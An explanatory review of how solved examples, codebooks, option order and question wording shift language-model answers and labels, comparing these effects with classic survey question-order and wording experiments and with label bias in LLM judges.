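# How In-Context Examples, Context Files and Question Framing Change the Answers and Labels of Language Models

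## What does it mean for examples, context or wording to bias an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Researchers use these models to sort social-media posts into categories, developers use them to grade the output of other models, and social scientists give them questionnaires. The answers depend both on the item in question and on what surrounds it, including solved examples, background documents, the order of the options and the wording of the question. Users want some of that dependence. The rest is bias, a regular push toward one answer caused by something irrelevant to the item.

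Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the comment "Did you even open the article?", posted under a news article, is hostile. The researcher also supplies a file that defines hostility and four other comments with their correct labels, two hostile and two not. The model answers "yes", but when the researcher puts the same four examples in a different order, it answers "no". The comment and the meaning of hostility are the same both times, so there is no better reason for one answer than for the other.

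### The parts of a prompt

A prompt is everything the model reads before it answers. Chat models divide it into a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user message, which holds the request. The four solved comments are in-context examples, or "examples" for short (many papers call them demonstrations), and they can go in either part. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) compared four positions for them, at the start and end of the system prompt and of the user message. The file of definitions is a context file, a separate document that software loads alongside the request. Social scientists would call this one a codebook, because it contains the written definitions and rules that coders use to assign labels.

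*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) includes a real prompt of this kind. The system prompt sets the task of labeling tweets for offensive language and hate speech, gives definitions, specifies the order and codes of the two labels, and shows one labeled tweet as an example. The user message contains a one-line request and the tweet to label. The model returned only two codes.

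Prompting a model without examples is called zero-shot use, and including a few examples makes it few-shot. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tried both on a task very similar to the one above. Nine models labelled toxic comments from five datasets under four conditions: with the task name alone, with the dataset's official definition, with four examples, and with both the definition and the examples.

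In survey-style annotation, the model picks one of a fixed set of answers for each item, as a survey respondent or a human coder would. Reiter and colleagues compare prompting a model with administering a survey, and the comparison fits because people's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), human coders marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the one on offensive language. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, also labels items, in this case responses. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, the correct answer and a model's response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning.

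### How a label is read off

A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can compare those of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer begins, and take the more probable word. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had models judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words. Laubrock added up the probabilities of each word's different spellings, averaged over both orders of the options, and left out of the statistical comparisons any condition in which the two words together received less than 30% of the probability.

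Providers of commercial models often withhold these numbers. For instance, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) evaluated GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 through interfaces that did not expose them. Researchers usually rely on repeated sampling instead, giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, drew 20 responses per question in each condition. The resulting estimates are usable but coarse, since with 20 draws the standard error of a share near 50% is about 11 percentage points.

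*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to models, groups the methods for getting a label from a model into token probabilities, restricted generation (the model may output only one of the permitted options) and open generation, where the model first answers freely and a second step sorts that answer into a category. The methods can yield different labels. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by token probability and 45.7% by generated answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively.

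How researchers extract a model's answer also affects how unstable the model looks. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models predict the survey answers of described individuals, and varied the order of the options and whether they appeared as words or letters. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when the researchers read the answer from the first token's probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to choose from a restricted list. Hua and colleagues found a similar effect on a multiple-choice science test. Across 12 phrasings of the prompt, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 under scoring by probability and 0.005 when an LLM judge assessed the written answers.

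Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in older studies is an artefact of how answers were scored. This is convincing for questions with a known right answer, but prompt sensitivity remains a problem for annotation. The models that Reiter and colleagues tested returned short codes that are hard to misread, yet their labels still depended on whether the researchers sent tweets singly or in batches, and on whether they requested the two labels together or separately.

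### Information and framing

A changed answer is not a fault if the prompt has supplied new information. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a plain-language account of the toxicity study, gives the example of "you are awful at this". The comment may count as toxic under the rules of an online game, because it insults another player, but not under a definition of hate speech, because it targets no protected group. A model that gave the same label under both definitions would be ignoring its instructions. In the study's experiments, the models did respond to the definitions. Narrow definitions led them to apply the toxic label too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones too often, by 9 to 13 points.

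A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by presenting a question differently while keeping its relevant content the same. Such changes in presentation include reordering the four examples, changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", and numbering the options instead of lettering them.

A single example can both inform the model and frame its answer. If the researcher replaces the last of the four comments with a sarcastic one labelled "hostile", the model can learn that sarcasm counts as hostile, which is information about the category. But the change also puts the word "hostile" right before the new comment, and it may raise the share of hostile labels from two in four to three in four. If the model's answer for the new comment, "Did you even open the article?", then changes to "yes", any of these three effects could be the cause.

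In Laubrock's experiment, labelled examples helped the models but also risked biasing them. With 16 correctly labelled examples, models became reliably better at telling AI texts from human ones in 8 of 11 conditions on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, so the models learned something about which features go with which label. Two examples hardly helped. Laubrock also had to alternate the label of the final example between sets, because few-shot answers are sensitive to that label.

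Even the mix of labels may or may not be evidence, depending on how the researcher chose the examples. If the researcher drew them at random from the comments to be labelled, three hostile ones out of four are weak evidence that hostility is common there, and a sensible coder would lean slightly toward "yes". If the researcher balanced them on purpose, as Casanova and colleagues did, the mix is not evidence of how common hostility is. Researchers often don't state in the prompt how they chose the examples, so the same shift in the answer can be a fair inference or a bias depending on a fact the model doesn't have. Researchers can tell the two apart only with experiments that vary order, mix and content separately.

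### A simple model of the push

It helps to put the item and the prompt on one scale. The log-odds of an answer with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. The simplest account of a biased answer is then a sum:

log-odds of "yes" = evidence in the item + push from the prompt

A clearly hostile comment might have evidence of +2.0 and a borderline one +0.3. With no push, the model answers "yes" with probability 88% for the clear comment and 57% for the borderline one. If the order of the examples adds a push of −0.5, the clear comment falls to +1.5, or 82%, and the borderline one to −0.2, or 45%. The push multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 0.61 in both cases, but if the label is whichever answer is more probable, only the borderline comment's label changes.

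A push of −0.5 flips only the items whose evidence lies between 0 and +0.5. The number of answers that change therefore depends on both the size of the push and how many items lie near the border. The same prompt could look harmless when tested on blatant insults but unreliable when tested on sarcastic remarks, which are more often borderline.

Psychologists have long made the same distinction in signal detection theory, which Laubrock applies to language models. Sensitivity is how well a judge's evidence separates the two kinds of item, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before answering "yes". A uniform push changes only the criterion. It cannot reorder the items, so it cannot explain why a model rates harmless comments as more hostile than hostile ones.

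The sum is a simplification that sometimes fails. A stated base rate is a fair test of it, because it should shift the log-odds of every text by the same amount. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal observer, going from 20% to 80% adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of every text. Six base models, which had learned only to continue text, shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and by nearly the same amount for each text. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift varied widely from text to text. Additivity is therefore a tolerable approximation for the base models but a poor one for the assistants people use, at least at the sizes Laubrock tested (4 to 12 billion parameters).

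The item's own evidence may also lose weight when the prompt proposes an answer. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models an arithmetic problem along with a result that supposedly came from a tool or a user. They describe the outcome as the prior log-odds times a weight, plus a tilt toward the proposed result. The weights they measured on arithmetic were between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas a rational reasoner's would be 1. If something similar held for the hostile comments, a weight of 0.4 and a push of −0.5 would take the clear one from 88% to 57%, a far larger drop than the simple sum gives. This is uncertain, because proposing an answer is a stronger intervention than reordering a list.

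Zhang and colleagues placed meaningless strings of letters before benchmark questions and found a further departure from the additive model, under which every question would move equally on the log-odds scale. Questions on which a model was already unsure moved more, even on that scale, although the association was modest (a rank correlation of about 0.2). Some questions moved toward the right answer and others away from it.

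We can still expect answers on doubtful items to be the easiest to change. Casanova and colleagues found that a fuller prompt corrected 51.8% of zero-shot errors when the model's reported confidence was 60 to 70%, but 20.8% when it was above 90%. The pattern broke down only at very low confidence, among one-word fragments such as "noob" that no definition could make clear.

### Three measures that come apart

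Researchers report the effect of changing a prompt in at least three ways. The change in label rate is the difference in how often the model answers "yes". The flip rate, which Cobbina and Zhou call prediction change, is the share of items whose answer differs between two versions of the prompt. The change in accuracy is the difference in the share of correct answers. In the following invented example, human coders labeled 50 of 100 comments hostile.

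| Human label | Comments | Answer to prompt A | Answer to prompt B | Correct with A | Correct with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 30 | yes | yes | 30 | 30 |
| Hostile | 10 | yes | no | 10 | 0 |
| Hostile | 10 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Not hostile | 10 | yes | no | 0 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 40 | no | no | 40 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 50 "yes" | 30 "yes" | 80 | 80 |

Twenty answers flip between the two prompts, but accuracy stays at 80% because ten correct answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct. The estimated share of hostile comments drops from 50% to 30%, even though the prompts look equivalent when judged by accuracy alone.

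The label rate can also hide flips. If ten of the twenty had instead gone from "no" to "yes", split evenly between corrections and new errors, neither the label rate nor the accuracy would have changed. With two labels, the flip rate adds the changes in both directions, while the change in label rate and the change in accuracy each subtract one direction from the other. Neither can exceed the flip rate, and both can be zero when it is large.

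Casanova and colleagues measure flips with two rates. The rescue rate is the share of wrong answers that the new prompt corrects (10 of 20 in this example), and the corruption rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong (10 of 80). In their own data, adding a definition of hate speech from another dataset changed 17.5% of the zero-shot labels, while average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for newer models on questions with a right answer. Meaningless text changed GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by no more than 2.1 points on any of four benchmarks, but on one of them, MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26 points.

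Some answers would flip even if the prompt stayed the same, because sampling is random. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many by drawing mock comparison groups from the answers given without added text, and subtracted that amount from their figures. Reiter and colleagues ran every prompt three times. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same prompt and 0.76 between different designs of the task, so most of the models they tested were far more consistent when a prompt was repeated than when the design changed. But for Llama 3.1 8B, kappa between runs of the same prompt fell as low as 0.19. With a model like that, a high flip rate between two prompts may be due almost entirely to chance.

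## How do questionnaires change what people say?

Long before language models existed, survey researchers knew that the form of a question can change the answer, and they measured the effect with split-ballot experiments. In these experiments, the researcher randomly divides a sample into halves and gives each half a different form of the question. Because the split is random, the halves hold much the same opinions, so a difference in their answers beyond sampling error must come from the form. With 500 people in each half and answers near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points.

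Each respondent normally sees only one form, because someone who answered both might remember the first answer and repeat it. The experiment therefore measures the change in label rate but not the flip rate, and it can understate how many answers depend on the form. A difference between the forms also doesn't show which one is better. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review of these experiments, Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out that researchers can in principle check a reported wage against a record but have no such check for an opinion.

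### From question to answer

In the usual account of answering, developed by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, a respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and reports it in the terms offered. Errors can enter at each of these four steps. Kalton and Schuman describe a study in which researchers asked people what proportion of their evening viewing they spent on news programmes. Only 1 of the 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion. In a check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales, 1 in 6 householders had reported the wrong number of rooms, apparently because they used their own idea of a room instead of the official definition. A coder with a firm idea of hate speech can ignore a codebook's definition in the same way. People also remember events as more recent than they were, and more people report voting than election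 returns show.

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher, attributes many effects of a questionnaire's form to satisficing, in which respondents who lack the motivation or ability to go through all four steps settle for the first answer that seems good enough. Norbert Schwarz, a social psychologist, adds that even careful respondents use the questionnaire's form to infer what the researcher wants to know.

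In an experiment that fits Schwarz's point, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. When respondents answered in their own words, 21.3% mentioned stimulating work and 1.8% opportunities for promotion. When respondents chose from a card with five options, 59.1% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment and 17.2% picked chances for advancement. Nearly 60% of the free answers fell outside the five options, but only 1% of the people with the card gave an answer not on it. Some of the gap arose because the categories did not match exactly, but differences remained after Schuman and Presser rebuilt the list from the free answers.

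Effects that come from satisficing should shrink when respondents try harder or find the question easier. Effects that come from cues in the form may not, because an attentive reader may be more likely than a careless one to pick up a cue.

### Wording

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Schuman and Presser gave half of their respondents the statement that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and gave the other half the reverse. Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with the first statement would equal the share disagreeing with the second, but Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. If everyone chose a side, 56.8% agreed with the second statement, so a majority agreed with each statement, and at least 16.4% of respondents must have been ready to agree with either.

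The additive model, in which evidence and push add up to the log-odds of an answer, gives a rough estimate of this bias. If we treat the percentages as one respondent's probabilities, the log-odds of agreeing are +0.39 for the first statement and +0.27 for the second. Their average, +0.33, is the push toward agreement. Half their difference, about 0.06, is the lean toward blaming individuals. Without the push, opinion would have been split 51% to 49%.

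Donald Rugg found a different asymmetry in 1941. When he asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% of respondents said no, but only 46% of another sample said it should forbid them. Schuman and Presser found the same pattern in the 1970s. Not allowing something amounts to forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and people with weak views tend to answer "no" to both questions. Acquiescence cannot explain the gap, because it would have led more people to say "yes" to forbidding the speeches and fewer to say "no" to allowing them.

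The best-known framing effect concerns gains and losses. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same, but only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which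 would make the two versions differ in content as well as wording.

Adding an opposing view to an item can also change its content. According to Kalton and Schuman, answers usually change little when "Do you favour X?" becomes "Do you favour or oppose X?", but they often change a lot when the new wording names a real alternative, as in "Do you favour X or Y?" The alternative gives respondents a new choice to think about, so a shift in their answers is not necessarily a bias.

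### The answers on offer

The order of answer options can favor either the first or the last. Someone reading a list can settle on an early option before considering the rest (primacy), while someone listening to an interviewer has the last option freshest in mind (recency). *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) tested the primacy explanation using a question about the qualities people value in children from the General Social Survey, a large American study. It found the predicted primacy effect, which was strongest among the respondents with the least cognitive sophistication.

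Early evidence on spoken questions was mixed. In one set of experiments with four simple questions, any advantage went to the first option and was only about 2%. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, later analysed 548 Gallup telephone experiments and found mostly recency effects. These occurred most on questions that were hard to understand, especially among respondents with the least education. Satisficing would produce this pattern and would also explain why the simple questions had shown so little effect.

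Questionnaires can change factual answers too. In a telephone experiment on family income, one form asked whether income was above $5,000, then above $7,500, and so on up to $25,000, stopping at the first "no". Another form started at $25,000 and went down, stopping at the first "yes". The share reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% on the first form and 63.7% on the second. Some respondents may have given whichever answer ended the questioning.

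Many people choose a neutral option if the question includes one. In two series of experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, offering a middle position raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in the first series and 15 to 49 in the second. In the first, the added neutral answers came proportionally from both sides, so the balance between "for" and "against" stayed the same. In the second, the balance shifted in two of three comparable experiments.

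Without a "don't know" option, people give opinions they may not really hold. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that few respondents could have heard of, 30% expressed a view. Offering "no opinion" as an answer cut this to 10% or less. On more ordinary topics, first asking whether respondents had an opinion typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. The split among those who still gave an opinion usually stayed about the same.

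### The questions that came before

An earlier question can pull a later answer toward it, which psychologists call assimilation, or push it away, which they call contrast. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes an example of assimilation in a poll from December 2008. When asked whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied. Among people who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance, 88% said so.

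Kalton and Schuman describe an effect in the opposite direction. When a survey asked first about driving standards in general, 34% of respondents said that standards had fallen. When the same question followed one about younger drivers, only 27% said so. Some respondents may have assumed that the general question excluded young drivers, since they had just been asked about them. That would be a reasonable inference about what the researcher wanted, as Schwarz's account would predict. This subtraction effect appeared only among respondents aged 45 or older.

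Two of these effects have also appeared outside the United States. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) reports a retest of them with 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. One was a subtraction or contrast effect, and the other came from a norm of evenhandedness, where people who have just granted something to one side feel obliged to grant it to the other.

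Earlier questions sometimes improve later answers. In the American National Crime Survey, half of the adults in one sample answered a long series of questions about safety and the police before reporting crimes against them. They reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. The extra reports were mostly of minor incidents, which are easy to forget, and the analysts concluded that the added questions had improved reporting.

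### The Clinton-Gore poll

In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses the poll as its main example.

| Order | Clinton honest | Gore honest | Gore's lead |
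|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Gore first | 57% | 68% | 11 points |

Gore led by 18 points (68% to 50%) when each man was asked about first, and by 3 points (60% to 57%) when each was asked about second. Wang and Busemeyer call this a consistency effect, because the two ratings are closer together in second place. More simply, the rows of the table show that people who were asked about Gore first were 7 or 8 points more favourable to both men.

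Under the QQ (quantum question) equality, the share of respondents who say "yes" about one man and "no" about the other is the same in both question orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that in the Gallup poll this share was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The ratings could have risen just as much without the shares matching. If starting with Gore had turned 7 people in every 100 from a double "no" to a "yes" for Clinton alone, and another 8 to a "yes" for Gore alone, the share would have gone up by 15 points. The simplest reading of the actual result is that most of the movement was from a double "no" to a double "yes".

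Wang, Solloway and colleagues found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, mostly national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, 2014). The equality follows from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. In the simplest version, a person's belief is an arrow on a plane, and each question has its own pair of perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no". The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, and giving the answer turns the arrow onto that axis. The chance that the second answer differs from the first then depends only on the angle between the two questions' axes, which is the same whichever question comes first.

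The equality does not prove that the quantum model is right, because Kang shows that an ordinary probability model also satisfies it. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If p and q are the shares of "yes" that the two questions get in first place, the answers disagree with probability

(1 − r) × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

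and swapping p and q changes nothing. For the Gallup poll, r = 0.4 gives second-place ratings of 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore, close to the real ones. But it also implies that 30% of respondents would disagree with themselves across the two questions, well above the actual 22%. The model does badly on other surveys too. It implies that order effects grow in proportion to the gap between the two first-place ratings, and in the human data the correlation was only 0.04.

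The quantum model also has a problem, because its standard form cannot account for both order effects and people's tendency to repeat an earlier answer when the same question is asked again. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* includes a proof of this. The regularity in the surveys is therefore much better established than any explanation of it.

### Human coders as respondents

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) compares human annotation to filling in a web survey. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that survey research can help developers collect better training data.

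Beck and colleagues tested the comparison by varying how the questions about each tweet were split across screens. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) presents their first experiment, in which each coder labelled 20 tweets. With both questions on one screen, coders marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. In the versions with separate screens, the hate-speech share was 7.3 points lower when that question came second, as mentioned earlier.

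A larger experiment, in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 coders to five designs. All five used the same tweets and definitions, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels per design.

| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
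| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The order effect was much smaller here than in the first experiment. Asking about hate speech second for each tweet lowered the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by 1.4 points instead of 7.3. Splitting the questions across two screens had a larger effect, raising the share of tweets marked as offensive by 7 points. On the single screen, coders could tick either label, both or neither, so a satisficing coder might have ticked one and moved on.

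Coders also used both labels less in whichever batch came second, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language, possibly because of fatigue. Beck found a small effect of the same kind within the task. The more tweets people had already labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. Readership surveys show a larger decline. In one that Kalton and Schuman cite, reported readership of weekly magazines was only three-quarters of its usual level when they came last in the list instead of first.

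The designs also led to different labels for some of the same tweets. *Annotation Sensitivity* measures the agreement between the majority labels from each pair of designs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. The screens caused only part of this disagreement, because two groups of coders using the same screens would also have disagreed on some tweets.

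Effort also matters when people check a machine's labels. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, coders reviewed labels they believed an AI had produced. They were less likely to correct an error if flagging it meant they also had to supply the right value. People who were more sceptical of AI checked the labels more accurately.

Researchers later use labels like these to evaluate models. A model that marked 33% of the 3,000 tweets as hate speech would almost match the rate from coders who had labelled all the tweets for hate speech first. Compared with the labels from the single screen, the same model would seem to overuse the category by about 6 points. The single screen is probably the most common design, according to *Annotation Sensitivity*, because it takes the fewest clicks.

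## Do the labels on the examples pull the answer toward them?

Tony Zhao and colleagues' 2021 paper *Calibrate Before Use* identified three biases in how GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, sorted texts into categories. The model overused the label that most of its examples carried (majority-label bias) and the labels of the examples nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). Regardless of the examples, it also favored answer words that are common in ordinary text (common-token bias). If a researcher's four example comments are labeled "not hostile", "hostile", "hostile" and "hostile", in that order, majority-label and recency bias both push the next answer toward "hostile".

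A year later, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels on examples with random ones and found that models lost little accuracy. This seems to contradict the GPT-3 study, because if labels strongly influenced the answers, random labels should have lowered accuracy more.

The findings are compatible because they concern different properties of the labels. Majority-label bias depends on how often each label appears in the examples. Random labelling makes the labels unrelated to the texts but leaves their proportions roughly even, and the examples still show which answers are allowed and in what form. A model that can already recognise hostile comments may need little else from the examples.

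Suppose the researcher tosses a coin to label each of the four comments. Of the 16 possible outcomes, 6 have two of each label, 8 have three of one label, and 2 have all four the same. An uneven draw is as likely to push the model toward "hostile" as toward "not hostile", so the effects largely cancel over many draws. Even in a single draw, the effect can change many of the model's answers without changing its accuracy. With eight examples, all the labels match in only 2 of 256 outcomes, so an experiment with random labels rarely tests that case.

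Random labels sometimes lower accuracy substantially. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave three small models descriptions to label as dog, cat, bird or fish. Accuracy was 78% to 92% with balanced labels on the examples and 45% to 73% with random ones, which is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Eight examples with the same label

Liu's main experiments use a mix of labels that random labelling almost never produces. In the simplest one, a base model reads eight short descriptions, each followed by its label, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog", then labels a ninth. Liu compared balanced labels with eight that were all "cat". The table shows how often each model rated "dog" more probable than "cat" when the ninth description was of a dog.

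| Model | Balanced labels | All eight "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

These scores cover only descriptions of dogs. After eight "cat" labels, the models answered "cat" almost regardless of the description, so they would have got nearly every cat right and scored about 50% on an even mix of the two animals. Eight "dog" labels likewise pulled the models toward answering "dog" for descriptions of cats. Liu found the same effect in three other tasks, in which models labelled things as positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small.

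Scores were poor even with balanced labels. Three of the six models scored close to chance (50%), and Llama-3.2-1B's score had a standard deviation of 39 points across random orders of the examples. Without any examples, the Pythia, Llama and larger Qwen models had scored 90% to 100%. Adding examples can evidently lower a small base model's score on an easy task, even when their labels are balanced.

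Liu then varied how many of the eight examples were labelled "cat". Accuracy fell in every model as that number rose, but much of Qwen3-8B's drop came at the last step, from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. The eighth "cat" label replaced the last "dog" in the prompt. Liu attributes the drop to the model treating the labels in the examples as a complete list of the permitted answers.

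The position of the odd one out matters too. When seven examples said "cat" and one said "dog", accuracy was 100% if the "dog" example came last and 0% if it came first, which is an extreme recency bias. The 42% may therefore be an average of prompts where the "dog" example came late and prompts where it came early. The result also complicates the idea that the labels serve as a list of permitted answers, because a "dog" example in first place puts "dog" on the list, yet accuracy was still 0%.

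Liu recommends ending every prompt with a correctly labelled example that differs from the rest. The experiment does not show that this works, because all the test items were dogs and a model that copied the last label would also have scored 100%. The final example may replace a bias toward "cat" with an equally strong bias toward "dog".

Even balanced labels can bias the answer if their order forms a pattern. When the labels alternated between "cat" and "dog", Pythia models with a billion or more parameters scored 72 to 81 points lower than when the same labels were shuffled. The models apparently continued the sequence instead of using the description. Alternating labels to keep them balanced could therefore introduce a new bias.

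Liu tested whether the labels on the examples act as a list of permitted answers by replacing the real labels with five meaningless words: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". When all eight examples were labelled "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mix of the five words, the models gave those words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence that the labels on the examples override the meaning of the item.

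That conclusion goes too far, because a person who saw eight animals labelled with words such as "foo" and "vex" would also answer with one of those words. The examples give no hint that "dog" is an acceptable reply. The 0.2% figure is also not unusually low. In the four-way task, models that saw no examples also gave the right animal a probability of 0.2% or less, because nothing in the prompt called for a one-word label, but they still ranked it above the other three animals 80% to 95% of the time. The nonsense labels do show that models take their answer words from the examples, which is usually what the researcher wants.

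Another experiment separates the form of the label from its content. When the examples used the labels "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that the answer began with "very" rose from less than 0.1% to between 74% and 98%, whatever the mix of the two labels. Copying this form is harmless and even useful. The mix did affect the next word, and this copying of content is the bias. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 80% to 86% if all the examples were positive and 5% to 17% if all were negative.

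### Where in the model the push arises

Liu traced the effect with activation patching. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces numbers (activations) that later layers build on. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that end in the same description of a dog, one with balanced labels and one with eight "cat" labels, and saves the activations from the balanced run. The researcher then repeats the "cat" run but swaps in the saved activations at a few layers. If the model now gives the same answer as in the balanced run, those layers carry enough of the difference between the prompts to account for the bias.

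Liu swapped the attention output at layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Attention brings in information from earlier in the prompt. The average probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the 44.3% it had with balanced labels. Liu also tried all 560 possible sets of three layers. On average, these sets closed 18% of the gap, and only one did better than layers 7, 10 and 11.

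Each attention layer in Pythia-1B has eight smaller units called heads. Swapping the output of four of the model's 128 heads closed 88% of the gap. But when Liu switched off the heads that seemed to promote "cat" most, the bias remained and accuracy with balanced labels fell. The heads therefore seem to pass on example labels in general, and other heads can take over when these are switched off. A developer therefore probably couldn't remove the bias by deleting a few parts of the model.

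The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, which gives a rough view of the answer as it forms. In Llama-3.2-1B, layers 9 to 11 rated "dog" above "cat" nearly 100% of the time with both prompts. With the prompt containing eight "cat" labels, this fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer in its middle layers and that later layers override it. Patching supports the role of the later layers, although in this model five layers had to be patched to close 89% of the gap.

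If this is right, the examples leave the model's assessment of the item unchanged and alter the answer afterwards, much as the additive model assumes. There are two reasons for caution. The accuracy figures count only dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every description would also score 100%. The same test on cats would be needed to rule this out. Also, with balanced labels the score fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, so the later layers turn many right answers into wrong ones even when the labels do not all agree.

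### A judge whose examples mostly say "Yes"

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of labels also affects an LLM judge. A video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama-3.1-8B judged whether each answer matched the reference answer by choosing the more probable of "Yes" and "No". The judge's prompt contained one of four sets of four solved cases, each set with a different mix of "Yes" and "No". With every set, the judge assessed the same 200 answers from each of two datasets. Two people also judged the answers. They disagreed on about one answer in seven, and another language model settled those disagreements.

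| Yes:No in the judge's examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2:2, set A | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2:2, set B | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3:1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "Yes" cases out of four, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. With three "No" cases, its acceptance rate did not fall. The extra acceptances were mostly mistakes. On NExT-QA, the judge with three "Yes" cases accepted 66 answers that people rejected and rejected 7 that people accepted. With three "No" cases, it accepted 33 that people rejected and rejected 30 that people accepted.

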